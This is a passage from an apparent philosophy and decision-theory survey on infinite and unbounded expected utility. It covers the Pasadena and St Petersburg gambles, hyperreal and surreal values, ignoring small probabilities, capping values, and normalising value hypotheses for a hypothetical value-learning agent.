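Comparing the Pasadena gamble with doing nothing still gives an undefined result, because the difference between them is the gamble itself. Vallentyne and Lauwers deal with such cases by taking the weak expectation of the difference between two options. For example, suppose one game pays a St Petersburg prize and another pays both that prize and the Pasadena payoff for the same series of tosses. Neither game has a finite weak expectation, but the difference between them has a weak expectation of ln 2, so the second game is better.

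They also allow the difference to be an interval. Meacham gives the example of a game whose prizes are the same sizes as those in the Pasadena gamble, but with signs arranged so that the running total keeps moving between 1 and 2 without settling on a number. The game still seems better than nothing. Meacham's full theory ranks it above nothing without using intervals. The theory applies the rising cut-off of Easwaran's principal values to the differences and counts one option as better if the total eventually stays above zero.

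### What matching by rank costs

Suppose that before a St Petersburg gamble, someone offers to toss another coin at the end, doubling the prize on heads and cancelling it on tails. For any particular prize, this is a fair bet. But if the agent accepts, its chances are 1/2 of nothing, 1/4 of 4 units, 1/8 of 8 units and so on. The original gamble is the same except that it gives a 1/2 chance of 2 units instead of nothing. Accepting is therefore one unit worse than declining under Difference Minimizing Theory, so the agent must refuse. Meacham accepts this result and concludes that some principles that are plausible in finite cases fail in infinite ones.

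A value learner can face the same problem without an extra coin. Suppose a machine can deliver a St Petersburg number of cakes or the same number of pies. The agent is certain that a pie is worth 1 unit and thinks a cake is equally likely to be worth 2 units or nothing. Dewey's formula averages over the hypotheses within each outcome, which makes cakes and pies equally good however many arrive. If the agent instead ranks all combinations of outcome and hypothesis from worst to best, the pies are 1 unit better.

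Matching by rank also brings back the sure loss that Russell and Isaacs described. Colyvan's rule does not rank the two St Petersburg tickets, so it gives Lin no clear reason to make her $50 journey. Under Difference Minimizing Theory, the tickets are equally good and the exchange is worth $100, so she goes. She then keeps her own ticket whatever the other has won, and so loses the $50.

Seidenfeld and colleagues proved a more general result in 2009 against treating options with the same chances as equally good. Let G be a St Petersburg gamble. Let H use the same tosses and one extra coin, doubling G's prize on heads and paying 2 units on tails, and let K do the same with heads and tails exchanged. All three give the same chance of every prize. But H and K together always pay exactly 2 units more than twice G, so

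(H − G) − (G − K) = 2.

If the agent treats the three gambles as equal, it seems that H − G and G − K should each be worth nothing, but then 2 certain units are also worth nothing.

Meacham replies that having no preference between two options is different from valuing them equally. H − G has unlimited gains and losses, and an agent may have no preference between it and getting nothing. If the agent valued them equally, adding one unit to either option would make the agent prefer that option, but here it would not. The absence of a preference therefore need not carry over from one pair of options to the next, although the proof requires it to. This is a reasonable answer, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Meacham's theory permits any option that no other option beats, so a machine that followed it would still need some way to pick one.

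### Stochastic dominance and an uncertain background

Stochastic dominance is a weaker and less controversial principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. The Altadena game stochastically dominates the Pasadena game, even when they are played with different coins. But on its own, the principle doesn't rank the options in many simple choices, such as one cake for certain against an even chance of three.

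Christian Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world can extend the principle much further. Suppose the total value of everything the agent cannot affect follows a Cauchy distribution centred on 0, with an even chance of lying within 1,000 units of 0, and each cake adds one unit to this total. The chance that the total exceeds 0 is then about 0.50032 with one certain cake and about 0.50048 with an even chance of three. The gamble also gives the total a better chance of exceeding any other level. The agent should therefore choose the gamble, even though the total has no expected value.

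Unlike expected value, stochastic dominance does not require the agent to pursue very small chances of huge prizes. One certain cake raises the chance of a positive total by about 0.0003. A gamble that succeeds with probability p can raise that chance by at most about p/2, because the total is already positive half the time. If p is below about 0.0006, no prize is large enough for the gamble to dominate the certain cake. The baking agent would therefore be free to use or ignore a factory with a one-in-a-million chance of delivering a St Petersburg number of cakes.

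The ranking of the even chance of three cakes also depends on the agent not knowing exactly how much value the rest of the world contains. If the agent learned the amount, neither option would dominate any longer, whatever the amount was. Someone who thinks this information should not affect a choice about cakes will find the argument unconvincing.

### Choices that change the tail

Comparing differences works much less well when an option changes the probability of extreme outcomes. Suppose again that the factory gives a one-in-a-million chance of a St Petersburg number of cakes and that baking ten cakes at home gives a chance of 10⁻³⁰. Under the unbounded hypothesis, the factory is better by

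(10⁻⁶ − 10⁻³⁰) × ∞ − 10,

which is infinite, so the agent uses the factory. It would do the same if the factory's chance were greater than the oven's by only 10⁻⁴⁰.

The agent can therefore act on ordinary considerations only if its options have exactly the same probabilities of extreme outcomes. An agent that calculates precise probabilities may rarely find such a match. Even a rounding error could create an infinite difference between two actions.

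Wilkinson shows how much depends on this. Using his model of the distant future, in which every option has an undefined expected value, he tests Colyvan's idea, in the version that matches outcomes by rank, on several kinds of choice:

- Two breakfast cereals leave the chances of every possible future the same. They come out equally good.
- Saving a life today adds a fixed amount of value and leaves the chances for the distant future unchanged. It comes out better than doing nothing.
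- A political campaign makes a good future slightly more likely and a bad one less likely. It also comes out better than doing nothing.
- An effort to prevent human extinction makes a long future more likely, whether good or bad. The difference between this and doing nothing is undefined.

The comparison is also undefined for options that change the risk of extinction and also have other effects. Wilkinson thinks many real choices are like this, and he considers this gap in the comparison a decisive fault.

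Wilkinson's own proposal, Invariant Value Theory, leaves out the same small fraction of probability at the top and bottom of the ranked outcomes, then shrinks that fraction to zero. When he applies this to the differences between options, it ranks all of these choices. But it also implies that, if the model leans towards good futures, the slightest increase in the probability of such a future is better than any finite benefit to people alive today. Meacham's theory and principal values imply the same. Wilkinson suspects that no risk-neutral extension of expected value can avoid this implication.

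His proposal also violates independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. He considers this tolerable because he has shown elsewhere that any theory that satisfies independence violates some other very plausible condition.

A value learner must therefore either leave its options unranked or let improbable, extreme utilities determine the ranking. A credence of 10⁻⁹ in a hypothesis that counts future lives without limit is enough to create this problem, since most important actions have at least some effect on how long civilisation lasts.

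### Giving infinite options different values

Another approach gives each option a value of its own but uses a larger set of numbers. Ord replaces the single symbol ∞ with the hyperreal numbers. These include many infinite numbers, as well as infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

Each hyperreal is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents the infinite number ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. Two sequences represent the same number if they are equal at a "large" set of positions, and any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large. Arithmetic works position by position, so ω + 1 is greater than ω and ω − ω is 0.

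Ord gives an infinite sum a value by treating the sequence of its running totals as a hyperreal number. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, so it equals ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

For the St Petersburg gamble, the answer depends on how the agent arranges the sum. If it goes through the coin tosses in order, each toss adds 1. If it goes through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, most of them add nothing, because the gamble pays only powers of two. A payoff of 2 contributes 2 × 1/2 = 1, a payoff of 4 contributes 4 × 1/4 = 1, and the next contribution comes at 8. The running totals are:

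| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed by coin toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
| Summed by payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | … |

The first sequence is ω. In the second, the total at position n is log₂ n, rounded down, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite but much smaller than ω, because log₂ n eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n.

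Ord sums by payoff and acknowledges that other arrangements can give incompatible answers. The choice of arrangement matters when an agent compares the gamble with other infinite goods. If an endless stream of happy days is worth ω, summing by payoff makes the gamble worse than any fixed positive chance of the stream, while summing by coin toss makes it exactly as good as the whole stream.

With either method, a 50% chance of the gamble is worth half as much as the gamble. Ord uses this against Hájek's argument that wagering for God only if a coin lands heads is as good as wagering outright. The two are equally good if the reward is ∞, but not if it is ω, because ω/2 is less than ω.

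The same arithmetic lets a value learner compare options whose expected values were infinite. For the agent with a uniform credence over the discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step had an infinite expected total. If the integral stops an infinitesimal distance, 1/ω, below γ = 1, that total becomes the natural logarithm of ω. A reward of 2 at every step has twice that total, so the agent can now tell the two apart.

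### Does this remove the need for bounded utility?

Ord argues that such values weaken a common argument for bounded utility. Many theorists adopt a bound because they see no other way to compare options with infinite expected values. He thinks the drawbacks are too great, since a bound changes how we should value finite things. For example, it implies that an additional happy life is worth less when many other happy lives exist. He considers it premature to change our values to solve a technical problem that may have a technical solution.

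This is a good answer to anyone who wants a bound on utility only to prevent paralysis. It doesn't address the dominance arguments against unbounded utility, which apply whatever numbers the agent uses. Ord partly concedes this, accepting Russell and Isaacs's argument that any finite price for a St Petersburg ticket is too low and any infinite price, including log₂ ω, is too high. His best guess is that we must give up the principle that an option is never worth more than every one of its possible outcomes.

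He considers denying that any guaranteed outcome could be worth an amount like log₂ ω. The gamble would then rank above all finite outcomes and below all infinite ones. But outcomes with values like this arise naturally in his theory. A stream that provides one unit of value only at times 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is worth about the square root of ω, which, like log₂ ω, is infinitely smaller than ω.

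### Sums without a definite value

The values of some infinite sums depend on which sets of positions count as large. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions form a large set, and −ω/2 if the even positions do. A rule called an ultrafilter consistently determines which sets are large, but there are many different ultrafilters. Whether an agent judges a gamble infinitely good or infinitely bad could therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter.

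Ord considers treating such sums as undefined, or picking one ultrafilter, but prefers to accept only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter. Many comparisons meet this test. For example, adding 7 to any term of the sum above makes the sum 7 units greater under every ultrafilter. Picking one ultrafilter would give every sum a value, but nobody can specify an ultrafilter in a finite description, so a designer could not write one into a program.

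Summing by payoff creates a further difficulty, because changing the payoffs moves terms to different positions. A St Petersburg gamble with one unit added to every prize pays 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. With a cut-off of 8, meaning that only payoffs up to 8 are counted, the original gamble has a total of 3 and the improved one has 3/2 + 5/4 = 2.75, because the prize of 9 is excluded. With a cut-off of 9, the totals are 3 and 3.875. The improved gamble has a lower total whenever the cut-off is a power of two. If the powers of two count as a large set, the improved gamble is therefore worth slightly less than the original, even though it pays more in every state.

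A value learner could not rely on such a method, because it would lead the learner to sometimes reject a guaranteed improvement. Ord recognises the general problem and suggests fixing it by adding up the outcomes by rank, from worst to best, as in Meacham's theory. Each extra unit then increases the total at every cut-off, and doubling every prize doubles the total. Ord presents this as a promising direction, not a finished theory.

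### Other limits of hyperreal values

Ord lists several more problems. There is no principled reason to stop a sum at ω instead of at another infinite number, such as ω/2, and any infinite stopping point seems to include terms beyond those at finite positions. For an integral over a continuous range, the value depends only on the totals at a sequence of separate points, so the method ignores anything that happens between them. It is also unclear how close an integral should come to a point where it becomes infinite. The discount-factor calculation stopped at a distance of 1/ω, but it could have used a different distance.

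The method also adds up only finite terms, which matters if a value learner has infinitely many hypotheses and some action has an infinite expected value under each of them. The agent must then sum infinitely many hyperreal numbers, and Ord does not yet have a satisfactory way to do that. His example is a world that contains ω units of value at every moment. Treating this like an ordinary sum of equal terms gives ω × ω = ω². But a world with 1 unit at the first moment, 3 at the second, 5 at the third and so on has running totals of 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so it is also worth ω². The two worlds get the same value even though the first is infinitely better at every moment.

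The hyperreals also add few new rankings. Ord notes that if an agent accepts only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter, it ranks options just as it would by the overtaking criterion, under which one option is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead. The hyperreals do add a measure of how much better it is, which the agent needs when it weighs the options by probability.

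An agent ranking endless streams of value might require that improving any moment makes a stream better and that rearranging finitely many moments makes no difference. Earlier proofs show that every ranking that meets both conditions either leaves some streams unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain mathematical objects exist without giving a way to construct them.

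### Surreal numbers and the return of swamping

Chen and Rubio (2015), in *Great Expectations*, propose a theory of expected utility based on the surreal numbers, a still larger system that contains the real numbers as well as infinite and infinitesimal numbers. They suggest that it solves many problems of infinite value, including Pascal's Wager and the Pasadena game. Baker examines their 2020 version and explains how its arithmetic removes paralysis. In the surreals, as in the hyperreals, ω − ω is 0, so an agent with some credence in an infinite gain and some in an infinite loss can subtract one from the other and get a definite answer.

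But Baker objects that this leaves swamping untouched. For any ordinary probability y above zero and any finite value x, however large,

y × ω > x.

Suppose the baking agent has a credence of 10⁻⁹ in a hypothesis under which some action has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good worth ω. The action is then worth at least 10⁻¹⁵ × ω, which is more than any finite number of cakes. The same problem arises if the good is worth log₂ ω, a smaller infinity. Baker makes a similar objection to utilities written as ordered lists, where an infinite-stakes hypothesis determines the first entry.

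This breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which rules out one outcome being so much better than another that any chance of it is worth more. Ord would either drop the axiom or let it use infinitesimal probabilities. Neither change stops hypotheses with ordinary positive credence from swamping the others.

Ord accepts that his theory is fanatical in this sense. He points out that sufficiently large finite stakes cause similar trouble, and his best guess is that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand. Morality might permit us to choose a large benefit for our own generation even if a small benefit for every future generation would be better. This may be a good answer for people, but a value learner takes the action with the highest value. To give it the same freedom, a designer would need to add a separate rule for when it may choose a worse action.

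Infinite numbers also make the missing exchange rate between value hypotheses more important. For example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong and 0.0008 in one on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong. If both wrongs count as −ω, lying scores −0.001ω and not lying scores −0.0008ω, so he should not lie. If the second wrong counts as −2ω instead, not lying scores −0.0016ω, so he should lie. Surreal arithmetic allows either assignment and provides no basis for choosing between them. If the theories that hold his other 99.82% of credence have only finite stakes, they cannot affect the result.

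## Ignoring small probabilities and capping values

An agent that uses infinite numbers can rank its options, but any hypothesis with infinite stakes still outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. A more direct remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714 for the problem he had posed the year before. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines what a precise version of this idea would look like.

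A value learner could use any of four cut-offs:

- An outcome threshold removes every outcome with a probability below some number t.
- Tail discounting lines up an option's outcomes from worst to best and removes a share t of the probability from each end.
- A credence threshold removes every value hypothesis with a credence below t.
- A hard cap keeps everything but counts any value above M as M, and any value below −M as −M.

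After removing something, the agent divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1. This makes almost no difference when t is small.

### Why an agent might ignore small chances

Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that agents should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities at stake. People who don't will pay nearly everything they own for a St Petersburg ticket and will very probably end up poor and "on death's door" for no reason.

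Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, makes the weaker claim that rational agents may, but need not, ignore outcomes of very low probability. He also allows the threshold to vary between situations. Smith developed the method for the Pasadena game. If outcomes with a probability below one in a million are ignored, only the first 19 terms of the game's series remain, and they add up to about 0.72 in any order. With the same threshold, the Altadena game is worth one unit more, about 1.72.

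The long-run argument for expected utility can also support ignoring probabilities below a threshold. Kosonen imagines that Satan offers to toss a biased coin every fifty years. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, and heads brings an enormous number of happy planets. Even over 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Accepting has the higher expected value because the prize is so large, but refusing every time will almost certainly turn out best.

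Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues instead that evidence is sometimes too coarse to support any particular very small probability. This applies to a value learner's credence of 10⁻⁹ in an unbounded hypothesis, since the designer chose that number and hardly any observation bears on it. But coarse evidence is just as compatible with a higher probability as with a lower one, and when the stakes are enormous, underestimating the probability is the worse mistake.

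### How much depends on the threshold

An outcome threshold always gives the St Petersburg gamble a finite value, but that value depends on the threshold. The last column shows a similar gamble that pays 4ⁿ units instead of 2ⁿ.

| Threshold | Value with payoffs 2ⁿ | Value with payoffs 4ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 13 | 16,382 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 17 | 262,142 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19 | about a million |
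| 10⁻⁹ | 29 | about a billion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 50 | about 2 quadrillion |

An agent with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ chooses a certain ten million units over the 4ⁿ gamble, because it values the certain units almost ten times as much. With a threshold of 10⁻⁹, an agent chooses the gamble, which it values more than a hundred times as much as the certain units.

Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, set the threshold at the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet set it at the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold, within reason. Kosonen finds this more plausible for personal preferences than for ethics. It may therefore be less plausible for a value learner, which acts on other people's behalf.

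No threshold rules out exactly the long shots that seem unreasonable. If utility is unbounded, the agent will give up any guaranteed good for some larger good whose probability is just above the threshold. The agent's behaviour can also change abruptly. Suppose the baking agent has a credence threshold of 10⁻⁸ and a credence of 10⁻⁹ in the hypothesis that n cakes are worth n. It therefore ignores the hypothesis and bakes at home. Evidence that favours the hypothesis by twenty to one then raises the credence to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Unless the agent also limits outcomes, the factory now has infinite expected value, so the agent uses it.

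A threshold on Solomonoff's prior would remove nearly everything. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ would keep only worlds that a program of 19 bits or fewer can generate, and even Monton's threshold would allow only 50 bits. So the designer would have to apply the threshold after the agent had seen a lot of evidence. Even then, the agent might have spread its credence over countless worlds that differ only in detail.

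### Splitting outcomes and hypotheses

Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and N and pays that many dollars. The game is clearly worth playing, but if N is large enough, every result has a probability below the threshold, and an agent that removes them all has nothing left to average. Beckstead and Thomas add that "ten years of happy life" can be one outcome or a great many, depending on how finely we describe the years. Kosonen considers merging outcomes that have the same utility. This works for the happy years, but not for Pruss's game, in which every result has a different utility.

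Splitting is a more serious problem for value hypotheses. Suppose a value learner has a credence of 0.6 that a cake is worth 1 and a pie nothing, and 0.4 that a pie is worth 1 and a cake nothing. It prefers two pies, with an expected value of 0.8, to one cake, with an expected value of 0.6. Now suppose its learning procedure splits the pie hypothesis into a thousand versions, on which a pie is worth between 0.95 and 1.05, each with a credence of 0.0004. If the learner ignores hypotheses with a credence below 0.001, it removes all thousand and makes the cake, although its total credence that only pies matter is still 0.4.

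If a procedure learns continuous parameters, every exact hypothesis may have a credence of zero. The designer could group similar utility functions together before applying the threshold, but would then have to decide how similar functions must be to share a group. For example, an amplification of a utility function implies all the same choices as the original, but its values can be a million times as large.

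Ignoring a hypothesis also removes the reason to investigate it. An agent that leaves pies out of its calculation expects to gain nothing by asking whether pies matter. Similarly, Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding any state of the world affects every act to which that state is relevant, and that the agent will refuse any bet on that state.

Still, a credence threshold is less drastic than leaving a hypothesis out of the pool, because the agent can keep updating its credence in the hypothesis and count it again if evidence raises that credence above the threshold. The threshold also makes the sum of amplifications finite, because at most 1/t hypotheses can have a credence of t or more. In the earlier example, the credence in the amplification by 2ⁿ was 10⁻⁹ × 2⁻ⁿ. With a threshold of 10⁻¹², only nine amplifications remain. One cake is worth 1/2 on the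 original scale, so each amplification adds 10⁻⁹ × 1/2 to the cake's expected value, and together they add 4.5 × 10⁻⁹.

### Dominance and preference cycles

With an outcome threshold, an agent may see no advantage in a free lottery ticket. If the chance of winning is below the threshold, the ticket comes out equal to nothing, even though it can only help. The agent could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this is not enough. Take a threshold of 0.03 and these two options:

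| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is better than A in one state and equal to it in the others. But the chance of $100 is below the threshold for both options, so the agent ignores it. A is then worth 0.5 × 10 / 0.99, or $5.05, while B is worth 0.49 × 10 / 0.98, or $5. A is worth more, so there is no tie to break and the agent chooses A.

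The agent could ignore improbable states instead of improbable outcomes. In another of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 0.02 and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Option A pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B always pays $10. Option C pays $1,000 on 1 and $1 otherwise. Comparing two options at a time, the agent has circular preferences:

- It prefers A to B, because a 2% chance of $1,000 is worth $20.
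- It prefers B to C, because it ignores the 1% chance that C pays $1,000.
- It prefers C to A. Since C pays different amounts on 1 and 2, these are now separate states, and each is improbable enough to ignore. That leaves $1 against nothing.

Tail discounting avoids both problems. In the table, removing 0.03 of the probability from each end leaves both options with a 0.46 chance of nothing and a 0.48 chance of $10. The full expected values, $6 for A and $6.90 for B, then correctly break the tie in favor of B.

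A value learner could apply tail discounting to every combination of outcome and hypothesis, ranked by value. Splitting the pie hypothesis then does little harm, because the thousand versions give similar values and so lie close together in the ranking. Tail discounting also helps the agent with a uniform credence over the discount factor γ. If it removes a probability of 10⁻⁶ from each end of the ranking, a reward of 1 at every step is worth about 13.8, and a reward of 2 at every step is worth twice as much.

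But an agent that uses tail discounting may still take long shots. Kosonen notes that it may pay Pascal's mugger if it already has a large enough chance of something equally good for unrelated reasons. Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁶ and the agent has a 2 × 10⁻⁶ chance of receiving 10³⁰ cakes whatever it does. Someone offers it a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10²⁵ cakes in exchange for 1,000 certain ones. The chance of 10³⁰ cakes already fills the best millionth of the agent's prospects, which tail discounting ignores, so the prize of 10²⁵ counts in full. The offered chance is therefore worth 100,000 cakes, and the agent accepts.

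Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads to fanatical choices like those it was meant to prevent or produces circular preferences. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues more generally that nobody can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism while also accepting that preferences should not be circular, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that there is always something better and something worse. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should adopt an intermediate position.

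### Small risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that an agent that ignores small probabilities will accept terrible gambles. In Baker's summary, the agent treats a lottery with a near-certain penny and a tiny chance of doom as simply a penny. For example, an agent that ignores probabilities below one in a million would press a button that pays a penny but has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing everyone. Ten million presses would earn $100,000, with a 63% chance of killing everyone.

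Smith and Monton replied that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. It would then compare ten million presses with none, and refuse. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* likewise treats seatbelts as a way to reduce an overall risk. This is sensible, but the agent now needs a rule for which choices belong together, because it ignores the one-in-two-million total risk from five presses but not the one-in-500,000 risk from twenty.

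Small chances can also add up across agents. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that many separate defence systems could try to stop. If ten million systems try and each has a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Yet an agent that ignores probabilities below 10⁻⁶ and controls only one system won't try. If the agents consider their joint chance instead, what each should do depends on how many others face the same choice, even distant ones it cannot influence.

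An agent that discounts small probabilities can face another kind of loss even if it evaluates its choices together. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that this discounting violates the independence and continuity axioms, and that the violations can leave the agent open to money pumps, which are series of choices that lead to a sure loss.

The agent that ignores chances below one in a million, and so changes its preference between one cake and a two-in-a-million chance of a billion cakes, can lose in this way. Suppose it will receive a cake if two coins both land heads, and someone will then offer to exchange the cake for the chance of a billion. After two heads, the agent would accept. But before the coins land, it prefers its chance of the cake, and will give up a tenth of a cake to prevent the offer, even though it could keep the whole cake by refusing.

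Kosonen points out that Smith and Monton's reply cannot be used here. The agent could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but after two heads it would then have to refuse an exchange it considers a great improvement.

Martin Smith, a different philosopher, bases risk on normality instead of probability. On his normic theory, the risk of an event is low if the event would be abnormal and need a special explanation. Critics object that the theory cannot explain how risks add up. Smith (2026) replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* that a new interpretation partly avoids this problem. The normic approach probably doesn't help with the St Petersburg gamble, because a long run of tails needs no more explanation than any other sequence of tosses.

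### Hard caps

Pruss's repair trims extreme values to a cut-off instead of ignoring them. Kosonen describes a similar method, stochastic discounting. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the agent finds the largest payoff it has at least a one-in-a-million chance of equalling or exceeding, and treats anything larger as equal to that payoff. In the St Petersburg gamble, that payoff is 2²⁰ units. The first 20 payoffs contribute 20 units and all the later ones together contribute 1, so the gamble is worth 21 units.

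One version of stochastic discounting measures changes from the status quo instead of total value. For an agent that uses it, already having a chance of something as good as what the mugger promises is not a reason to pay. But Kosonen notes that this version must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

A fixed cap does not depend on probabilities. If no value can count for more than a million in either direction, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about 20.9 units, and every expected value lies between minus a million and a million under any prior. Smooth bounded curves and reward clipping in machine learning also keep expected values within limits. Unlike a smooth curve, a hard cap does not change ordinary choices, because each cake below the cap counts as much as the one before.

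The agent is indifferent between outcomes whose values are above the cap. If one million cakes is already above it, the agent has no preference between one million and two million, even if both are certain. It could break such ties by comparing expected uncapped values, but these may be undefined.

The designer must also decide whether to cap values before or after averaging across hypotheses. Suppose values are capped at ±1 million, and an outcome is worth 3 million under a hypothesis with a credence of 0.9 and −30 million under one with a credence of 0.1. Averaging first gives −0.3 million, which is within the cap, so the outcome is bad. Capping first gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 million, so the outcome is good.

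Averaging before capping reflects the difference in stakes but protects less against swamping. A hypothesis with a credence of 10⁻⁹ that assigns an outcome a value of 10¹⁵ can then push the average to the cap by itself. If the agent caps first, the same hypothesis adds only 0.001 to the average.

### Ignoring only what one knows to be false

Knowledge-first decision theory lets an agent ignore only what it knows to be false, such as a mugger's claim to magical powers. The unlikely outcomes of the St Petersburg gamble are harder to ignore on this basis, since many philosophers deny that we can know a lottery ticket will lose just because winning is very unlikely.

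Kosonen shows that this approach is also open to money pumps. Ticket A pays a great prize if you guess all seven numbers in a lottery. Ticket B pays a modest prize if you guess at least five. Suppose you know that A will lose but do not know that B will. You hold B, and if you get five numbers right, someone will offer you A in exchange. You would then no longer know that A will lose, so you would accept. But now you regard A as worthless, so you pay to prevent the offer.

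You could avoid this by holding that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Then you could not know that A will lose while being unsure whether you are about to lose that knowledge.

The main difficulty for a value learner is that it may not be able to know that a value hypothesis is false. Baker argues that nobody knows all the hypotheses with very high stakes to be false. Besides absolutism and extreme amplifications, his examples include longtermism, the view that many of our choices matter mostly because of their effects on the far future. Longtermism arguably follows from simply adding up everyone's welfare, and few people could claim to know that adding up welfare this way is wrong.

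Amplifications are harder to dismiss than the mugger's story. His story explains what we see much less well than the hypothesis that he is lying, whereas an amplification explains just as much as the original theory.

A value learner that only observes choices among ordinary outcomes is in an even weaker position, because those choices cannot show whether utility is bounded. It might know that the factory will never deliver 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cakes, but it would still have to include the hypothesis that this many cakes would be worth 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

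## Rescaling value hypotheses and voting among them

Amplified hypotheses are hard to rule out, but an agent can prevent the size of their values from giving them extra influence. It can rescale every value hypothesis to the same spread before averaging, or replace the average with a rule that depends mainly on credences, such as a vote.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) bases rescaling on the principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should, in some sense, have equal influence on decisions. Rescaling also gives a value learner an exchange rate between utility functions, which it otherwise lacks.

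### Variance and range normalisation

Suppose an agent can set its oven to high, low or off. It has 0.65 credence in a cake hypothesis, on which more cakes are better, and 0.35 in a smoke hypothesis, on which smoke from a hot oven is very bad.

| | Cake hypothesis (0.65) | Smoke hypothesis (0.35) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | −3,000 | −1,046 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 1.95 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

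The agent chooses low, and would still do so if its credence in the smoke hypothesis were only 0.002. Variance normalisation changes the values in four steps:

1. Find the mean value of the options under each hypothesis: 3 for cakes and −1,000 for smoke.
2. Subtract the mean from each value. This gives 3, 0 and −3 for cakes, and −2,000, 1,000 and 1,000 for smoke.
3. Average the squares of these differences to get the variance: 6 for cakes and 2,000,000 for smoke.
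4. Divide the differences by the square root of the variance, called the standard deviation: 2.45 for cakes and 1,414 for smoke.

A simpler method, range normalisation, sets the worst option to 0 and the best to 1 under each hypothesis. Economists call it the zero-one rule, and Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories.

| | Cake (variance) | Smoke (variance) | Average | Cake (range) | Smoke (range) | Average |
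|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.22 | −1.41 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Low | 0 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.675 |
| Off | −1.22 | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

The agent now chooses high under variance normalisation and low under range normalisation.

Both methods remove the effect of amplifications. If the smoke hypothesis gave high heat a value of −3 billion instead of −3,000, its standard deviation and range would be a million times larger, so the rescaled values would stay the same. Rescaling likewise makes the infinite series of amplifications that gave one cake and ten cakes the same infinite value identical to each other. They then count as a single hypothesis with their combined credence of 10⁻⁹, and the agent prefers ten cakes.

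### Why variance?

Range normalisation depends only on the best and worst options, which favours theories that put nearly everything into two categories. In an example from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Sophie can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range normalisation makes lying as wrong on the first theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the second. Under this method, Sophie should therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

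Variance normalisation usually gives such a theory less weight, because a theory that puts its options at two extremes has a large variance for its range. But this depends on how common the forbidden options are. If a fraction p of options is forbidden and all of them are equally bad, the gap between forbidden and permitted options is

1 / √(p(1 − p))

standard deviations. That is 2 if half of all options are forbidden and about 1,000 if one in a million is. An unlikely hypothesis can therefore still decide a choice that involves one of its rare forbidden options.

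MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also give two formal arguments for variance normalisation. In the first, they represent a theory's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. For ordinary straight-line distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. If distance is instead measured as the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports range normalisation.

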